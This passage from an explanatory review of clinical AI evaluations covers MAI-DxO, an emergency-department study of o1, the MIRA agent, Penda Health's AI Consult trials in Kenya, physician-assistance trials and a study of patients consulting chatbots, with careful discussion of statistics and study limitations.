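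Most of MAI-DxO's advantage over the doctors comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the journal cases, and the five roles added 4.3 percentage points. The roles had a larger effect on cost, which they cut by about a third, and on the accuracy of weaker models. Across the models the team tried in 2025, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, the average gain was 11 points. GPT-5 alone did hardly better than o3 had, so scores may be close to the highest that the benchmark's cases and judge allow.

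Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data. To check for this, the 2025 team held back the 56 newest cases until the system was finished. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. This check becomes less reliable with each new model, because the training data may include the journal's 2024 and 2025 cases.

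### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Journals publish cases that someone found instructive. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) also tested a model on emergency patients whom nobody had selected as interesting cases. The model, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, and two experienced internists each read the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient.

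They did this at three stages, seeing only what the chart contained at the time. According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the chart at triage held the nurse's note, with the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. After the emergency doctor had seen the patient, it also held the history, examination, laboratory results and written reports of scans. On admission to a ward or intensive care, it held the admitting team's notes as well.

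Two other internists had read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded every list without knowing who or what had written it. A computer had put the lists into the same format, and the graders could seldom tell the model's from the doctors'. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

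| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage the model was right about 51 patients, while the better of the two physicians was right about 42. By admission the difference was two patients and no longer statistically significant. The grading was also partly a matter of opinion, because before discussing a list, the two graders gave it the same score only 54% of the time.

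The same study tested an earlier release of the model, o1-preview, on several sets of written cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual reference works. A second test, which matters more for safety, used 18 training cases for which doctors had listed the diagnoses that nobody should miss, such as the torn aorta in the man with chest pain. The model named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. A model can be much better than physicians at finding the most likely disease but only about as good at naming the most dangerous ones.

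The preprint had the word "superhuman" in its title, but the journal version did not. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are mostly about who needs care first, who can go home and what to do immediately, and much less about the exact diagnosis. OpenAI had replaced o1 before the paper came out, and they expect newer models to do as well or better.

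### MIRA, an agent with its own health record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that fills in the patient's chart itself, whereas the Boston model read charts that other people had filled in. MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it questions a patient, requests an examination, orders and reads tests, prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges admission. It has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total. A second language model plays the patient and answers only from the history in a real patient's notes. In 933 conversations with MIRA or with doctors, the simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis too early.

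The cases were 574 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's final one in 88.9% of them. It missed only two of 148 cases of appendicitis but got just 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary infections right. For 311 of the cases, ten physicians worked in the same simulation:

| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed seniority |
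|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the real patient's blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

The last row suggests that the simulation held the doctors back. The hospital that treated these patients had run two to four times as many blood tests as the doctors in the study ordered for them. Doctors may do less when working through an unfamiliar interface on patients who don't exist than they would on a ward. If so, comparing the software with them makes it look better than it would against doctors in normal practice. Ferber and colleagues correctly point out that everyone worked under the same conditions, but those conditions may have been less natural for a surgeon than for a language model.

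In the same study, a physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found a wrong dose in 11 and a wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, in 15. None of the patients had a serious drug interaction or got a drug they were allergic to.

In a separate test, a modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit 80 patients with pneumonia or a lung clot. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed, and also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Hospitals with free beds could tolerate these unnecessary admissions, since they err on the side of caution. But 38 patients is a small sample. Software that wrongly sent home 8% of the people who needed admission would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 38 right.

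MIRA ran on OpenAI models from 2024. The team warns that its figures may be an upper bound because the models' training data could have included MIMIC-IV records, though access to the database requires registration. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* has since adapted the set-up to models that run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the hospital. It focuses on diagnostic reasoning and on how the models indicate their confidence.

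### Where high scores have misled, and what newer models change

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters that AI now gets perfect marks on multiple-choice medical exams but that real practice is different: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Three lines of research have measured parts of that difference, mostly with older models.

Language models' accuracy on exam questions fell sharply when Bedi and colleagues made "none of the other answers" the correct option, perhaps because the models had been recognising the right option instead of working it out. SDBench, the Boston study and MIRA all require an answer in the model's own words, so a model can't succeed that way. Their results show that the best models can reach the right disease without a list of options, but not how a current model would handle the reworded exam questions.

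Johri and colleagues turned written cases into conversations, and the models did worse when they had to ask for information. This gap has narrowed a great deal. In SDBench, a player has to ask for nearly everything, and o3 and GPT-5 solved almost 79% of cases on their own. When o1-preview was given the information up front for 143 cases from the journal that SDBench's cases come from, it listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. The cases and the scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but newer models that have to ask for information seem to do at least as well as a 2024 model that received it at the start.

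The gatekeeper, however, replies accurately and in clinical language, whereas the man with chest pain said "indigestion" and didn't mention the flight. MIRA's simulated patient is closer to a person, but its history comes from a summary that a doctor wrote at discharge, and Ferber and colleagues accept that real patients ramble, forget and contradict themselves. They tried six variations, including patients convinced that they were healthy and patients who spoke only German or French. Accuracy fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. None of the falls was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 80 cases per variation the study could easily have missed a real drop of several points.

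McCoy and colleagues found that models committed firmly to one answer in ambiguous cases. Newer models still do this when they work alone, which is dangerous because treatment for the wrong disease can do harm before anyone orders the test that would have corrected the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues reviewed a sample of cases and found that o3 kept to its first diagnosis, while MAI-DxO looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. 凤凰网 reports the same weakness in GPT-5 and gives an example from the *Science* study. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 focused on neurological causes, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding and lost teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a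 possible cause and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C. The best evidence of improvement here therefore comes from instructions that make a model challenge its own diagnosis, more than from the newer model.

Language models do comparatively well at a related skill, estimating probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues used five primary care questions, already answered by 553 clinicians, about how likely a disease was before and after a test. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview. On a question about blocked heart arteries, o1-preview came much closer than the clinicians to the reference value after the test result. Overall, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4.

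### What a written case leaves out

Several clinicians had already contributed to the chart in the Boston study. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, written before any doctor had seen the patient, and by admission the chart held the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan. The model's accuracy rose from 67% to 82% over the three stages, and some of that rise must come from reading the doctors' conclusions. The two physicians read the same conclusions, which also helps explain why they nearly caught up with the model. Brodeur and colleagues, citing Johri's study, say that cleaned-up cases may overstate how well models would do on messy data.

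In all three tests, someone else examined the patient. When MIRA asks for a physical examination, it receives a written finding. The doctor who wrote that the abdomen was tender had to decide where to press and how hard, and notice the patient's expression. Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that their study covers only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. The doctors in the study were also limited to text, so they lacked evidence they would have had at the bedside. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, also points out that there were no scans, no ECG and no patient present.

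Every patient in these studies also had a condition to diagnose. SDBench includes nobody who turns out to be healthy or to have a minor illness, so Nori and colleagues say they couldn't measure false positives. The Boston study included only patients whom doctors had decided to admit. Each of MIRA's cases had one of eight diagnoses, so it left out patients such as a breathless older person with heart failure, a chest infection and a new medication, any of which might be the cause. It also left out the many people who go home from an emergency department without a diagnosis and get better.

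Including those missing patients could considerably change how useful a system appears. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who see a family doctor about tiredness has a particular rare disease, and that a system recognises 83% of them but also wrongly suggests the disease to 2% of the others. Among 1,000 patients there would be about 20 false suggestions and, on average, slightly less than one true one, so about 4% of the system's suggestions would be right. A benchmark in which everyone is ill can measure the 83% but not the rate of false suggestions, which might be 2%, 0.2% or 20%. In a family practice, that rate decides whether the system is useful.

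Errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of patient. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, notes in the Science Media Centre's collection that Brodeur and colleagues don't analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. It misdiagnosed 25 of the 76 patients at triage, too few for much analysis, but a hospital would want to know whether those 25 were mostly elderly people, people who spoke little English or people with unusual symptoms. The Boston patients and the MIMIC-IV records that MIRA used come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, so neither study provides much evidence of how the models would perform elsewhere.

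### The next tests

All three research teams concede most of these points. Nori and colleagues write that their results don't establish that MAI-DxO works in real clinical decisions and that the next step is to try it on everyday patients. Ferber and colleagues ask for prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment they arrive instead of replaying old records. Brodeur and colleagues also ask for prospective trials, and want them to track safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. They argue that doctors' errors and delays, and lack of access to a doctor, already do harm that AI tools might reduce, in response to the view that AI advice is too risky for medicine.

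Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which emergency patients will talk to MAI-DxO in the waiting room. The researchers will compare its assessments of who needs care most urgently with those doctors make independently, according to 凤凰网. The partners have not published any clinical results. Triage is a sensible place to start because the Boston study found the model's lead was largest there, when the chart has the least information. But a missed danger also does the most damage at triage, and o1-preview had no clear lead in listing cannot-miss diagnoses.

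Google has already tried something similar with less urgently ill patients. In October 2026 the same hospital reported a feasibility study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. Ninety-eight patients typed their symptoms and history to AMIE at home before a clinic appointment, and the doctor could read the conversation or a summary before seeing them. A physician watched every conversation live. The study was large enough to show that patients will use the system and that a supervisor can step in, but too small to show how often a supervisor would be needed among thousands of patients.

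Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in the Science Media Centre's collection that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care, and that trials should measure harm, unnecessary tests and patients' outcomes. Measuring these requires giving a model's advice to some clinicians but not others and following their patients, rather than comparing the model's triage with a doctor's. Researchers in Kenya have done this with a language model in primary care.

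## Clinicians advised by a language model in Kenya

Clinical officers deliver much of Kenya's primary care. They train for three years, work for a year as supervised interns, and then see patients on their own. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Many patients therefore could not realistically see a doctor instead of a clinical officer.

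Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. It built a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checks clinical officers' work during the visit. Penda tested it in two studies in 2025, one on whether officers made fewer errors and one on whether patients did better.

### What AI Consult reads and when it warns

The officer records each visit in Penda's electronic health record. Whenever the officer finishes one of five fields and moves on, the software sends the record to the model without the patient's name (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs. The model also receives a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. Within about three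 seconds it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red as a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. The officer can then change the entry, in which case the model checks it again, or leave it as it is. AI Consult is therefore a decision-support tool, and the patient never sees it.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinical officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia. After an alert pointed out the anaemia, the officer added it to the diagnosis. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes another case. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and advised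 her to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model had only the heart rate she had typed in, so finding the defect depended on her listening to his heart.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. Its earlier software, a set of fixed reminders, helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but covered only some common conditions. The first version of AI Consult covered everything, but officers had to click a button to use it and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

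Early on, the model raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda loosened the rule for them, although the missing questions were reasonable. An officer who never asks about a symptom may therefore get no warning about it.

### Fewer errors in the records

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a first month in which officers got used to it, the results were:

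| Type of error | Fewer errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits means about 7 fewer errors per 100 visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult. Care may have been that poor, or the raters may have been strict. The raters also often disagreed. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained a diagnostic error, their agreement scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

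This disagreement can't explain the difference between the groups, because the raters didn't know who had the tool. Random errors in rating usually make a real difference look smaller. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked. The tool prompts officers to write more, so it can improve the record without improving the care. This is most likely in the patient history, where the gain was biggest.

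Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but about 60% didn't respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff are among the authors.

In the first month, officers with AI Consult finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in the other group, where the software ran but showed officers nothing. Penda then picked enthusiastic officers to coach their colleagues, and showed each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the other group stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 13% afterwards. Software fixes that Penda made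 in the first month may explain some of this growth, but the coaching probably mattered at least as much.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran the second study, a randomised trial, from April 22 to July 16, 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They randomised officers rather than patients because what an officer learns from the tool with one patient can affect how they treat the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help, but had no part in designing the trial or analysing the results.

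The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group the patient was in, then judged each reported event.

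Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

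### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

Suppose the trial had only two clinics, one of which treats sicker patients, and that the officers with AI Consult happened to see more of their patients at that clinic:

| | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 2,400 | 72 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,600 | 16 (1.0%) | 3,000 | 40 (1.3%) |
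| Both clinics | 4,000 | 88 (2.2%) | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful, as they did for the drug that doctors gave mostly to severely ill patients. Adjustment recovers the 25% reduction by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The real groups were just as uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Randomising 103 officers balanced the clinics less well than randomising thousands of individual patients would have. Officers also differ from each other, and there were only 196 failures, about two per officer, so a few officers with unusually ill patients could shift the raw totals.

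The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, and it was the trial's main analysis. But the result is weak evidence either way, because there were so few events and its direction depends on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, which is sensible when a clinic has only about 12 failures. Most of the estimates would probably have favoured AI Consult even if the clinics' own figures were mixed.

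### Better notes but the same prescriptions

Process measures show whether clinicians did the right things, while patient outcomes show what happened to the patients. The trial's process results were good where experts rated the notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

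The results were flat where the researchers counted what officers had done:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of 38°C or more given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 20% | 24% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Of those, patients who started treatment | 17% | 24% |
| Young children diagnosed with acute malnutrition, of those assessed | 38% | 36% |

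None of these differences is statistically significant. Some of the groups were very small, with only 59 patients in the whole trial receiving malaria drugs. But the blood-pressure figures come from about 2,800 adults in each group, and a high reading is a number in the record that the tool is supposed to detect.

One explanation is that officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been rating the model's writing. A treatment plan also includes advice and follow-up, which may have improved without any change in the drugs prescribed.

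Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, which is more than the $0.04 per patient it cost to run the model. The $0.04 excludes the cost of the software, the training and the staff who maintain the tool.

### What officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (92%), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

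Officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so officers who followed some or all of it made at least 484 of these 716 unjustified decisions. An officer might, for example, add the missing diagnosis but not order the test that should go with it.

The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. It could see the model's advice, which could have influenced its view of what the officer should have done. It also worked from records, which often don't explain why something didn't happen. In the earlier study, patients paid cash for more than 40% of visits, and patients may refuse tests they can't afford. Njeri told NPR that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong.

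### How large the trial would have to be

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That is a lot to expect of a tool that only gives advice. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, a fifth fewer failures, would still be worth having. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

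where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.020 and 0.016, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300 patients per group.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients you need. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300 patients per group.

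The figure of 17,300 per group assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, because a careful officer's patients all benefit from that care, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5, which gives about 26,000 per group, or 52,000 in total. Their trial had about 4,700 per group, and so had roughly a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

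Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. The team considered extending the trial to measure these outcomes, but decided against it after learning that this would take more than 100,000 patients.

A fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6% would be hard to detect but valuable. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would mean about 1,600 fewer failures annually. Model fees are $0.04 per patient, so preventing one failure per 250 patients would cost about $10.

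### No benefit, too few patients, or unused advice?

The trial's result has three plausible explanations, and more than one could be true.

The tool may not help patients. The numbers of prescriptions and diagnoses hardly changed, which supports this. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's release that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves, so even clearly better reasoning may change little. But two weeks is a short time. If Njeri had sent the baby home with a diagnosis of a cold, he would probably have got over the cold, and the trial could have counted him as a success. The benefits of finding high blood pressure or anaemia also come after day 14.

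The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely, but their results support this only for a very large one. The confidence interval barely excludes the halving of failures they had planned for, and it is compatible with anything from a slight increase in failures to a reduction of a third or more.

Some of the advice can't have helped patients because officers didn't follow it. The trial added no incentives to follow it, while Penda's coaching had cut unresolved red alerts by about half in the earlier study, so the tool may work better with coaching than it did in the trial. The control group may also have performed better than usual. The earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, at nearly all the same clinics, and the trial's entry rules didn't exclude officers who had used AI Consult, so some control officers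 had probably spent weeks learning from it. Officers at the same clinic also talk to each other, and an error in the settings briefly gave some control officers access to the tool.

The evidence suggests that AI Consult improves what officers write and probably some of what they do, and that any benefit to patients over two weeks is modest. GPT-4o is now old, but a better model might not change this much, because GPT-4o's red alerts were already right far more often than officers fully followed them.

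### Trials of physicians using language models

Other trials have tested how doctors use a language model's advice, mostly on written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference works. Graders scored their full reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

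The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), asked 92 physicians what to do next for patients in five cases. This time, physicians using GPT-4 did better, scoring 43.0% on average compared with 35.7% for the others, but they took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the estimated advantage from 6.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Wrong answers lost no marks, so a physician could gain by listing every reasonable action the model suggested. In a separate check, reviewers rated 7.7% of the answers with GPT-4 and 7.5%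 of those without it as risking severe harm.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the 2024 cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they wrote their own first. The score without AI was 75%, almost the same as in 2024.

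The improvement over the 2024 trial suggests that the way a model presents its advice matters. But the scores without AI come from the physicians' first answers, before they consulted the model, and a second look at the same case might have raised their scores somewhat even without AI. These physicians also had more experience with language models than those in the 2024 trial.

The gains in diagnostic accuracy from using a language model are small on average. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies that compared physicians' diagnoses with and without a language model. Accuracy improved by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a median doctor to about the 59th percentile. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic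 Accuracy* (2025), found a similar improvement of 0.20 in 15 studies.

AI systems should also be compared with the tools doctors already use. In the ALLIANCE trial, described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after using either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI system and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. The AI group took 94 seconds per case and the search group took 206, so the AI system saved time but did not improve accuracy more than search did.

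### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can make a doctor perform worse with a less accurate AI system than with a more accurate one. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to check its output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Each physician could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

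Physicians given correct recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases, and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained and could choose whether to use the model. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than no model.

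Kenya's officers had the opposite problem and often left good advice unused. A clinician is a useful safeguard only if they reject bad advice more often than good advice. If the officers had ignored 23% of the red alerts at random, they would have blocked about 10 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations and lost about 213 of the 918 good ones. An overall rate of adherence therefore doesn't measure how well a clinician can tell good advice from bad.

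Doctors can also miss good advice because they don't open the system that gives it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested a system called SHAKED in a busy emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports the results for 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 20% chance four hours later. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

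AI Consult avoids this problem by checking every visit automatically. This makes its advice hard to miss, but a tired clinical officer may still not act on it.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI might also become worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before its introduction to about 22% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

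At Penda, early evidence instead suggested that officers were learning from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. Some officers, though, may only have learned what to write in the record to avoid an alert. Nobody has reported how the officers would do if Penda switched the tool off.

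The difference may come from whether the software or the clinician acts first. The colonoscopy software marks a spot while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can get used to waiting for the mark. AI Consult gives feedback after the officer has written something down.

Asking the clinician to go first protects their skill, but it may not give the current patient the best answer. In Everett's trial, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it had been shown them, and in 3% of cases where it hadn't. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer. A second opinion obtained this way may partly repeat the doctor's own. Everett and colleagues also found that physicians who saw the model's analysis first made better final diagnoses and plans, by about 9 percentage points.

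### Does AI do better without the doctor?

After the 2024 trial, it became common to claim that AI alone beats AI with a doctor. The three trials that measured all three conditions give a more mixed picture:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (what to do next) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
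| Everett and colleagues, 2026 (diagnosis) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

AI alone had a large lead in the 2024 trial and no statistically significant lead in the other two. The estimates for AI alone are imprecise because they are based on only 18, 25 and 30 answers. In the second trial, the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a 9-point lead for GPT-4 alone to a 7-point lead for physicians using GPT-4. The claim is therefore true of one trial, in which physicians got a general chatbot and little guidance.

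The three trials still don't support the idea that a doctor and a model together do better than either alone, because the doctor did not measurably improve on the model's own answers in any of them. The Kenyan red alerts look even worse for the clinicians, since the panel faulted 42 of the model's 1,000 recommendations and 716 of the officers' responses to them.

But those 1,000 alerts include only cases in which the model flagged a problem, so they leave out the errors it missed. In the 2025 study, the physician raters found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where AI Consult's last treatment check was green. And in the American trials, the AI tested "alone" still received a written case, with findings a physician had already gathered, and a prompt the researchers had prepared.

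Every group in the Kenyan trial had a clinician, so the trial can't show how the model would do on its own. Each alert depended on an officer who had asked the questions, taken the pulse and typed in the answers. Without the officer, the patient would have to supply that information.

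## Patients who ask a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has to do part of the clinical officer's job. They must notice what matters, type it in and decide what to do with the answer. Nobody reviews the answer first, so the chatbot works like an autonomous system, even if its maker says it isn't meant for diagnosis.

According to OpenAI figures quoted in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026), 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and more than 5% of all its prompts concern health. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which one in four American adults said they used AI tools for health advice.

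### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works with 1,298 British adults in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

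The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models:

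| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
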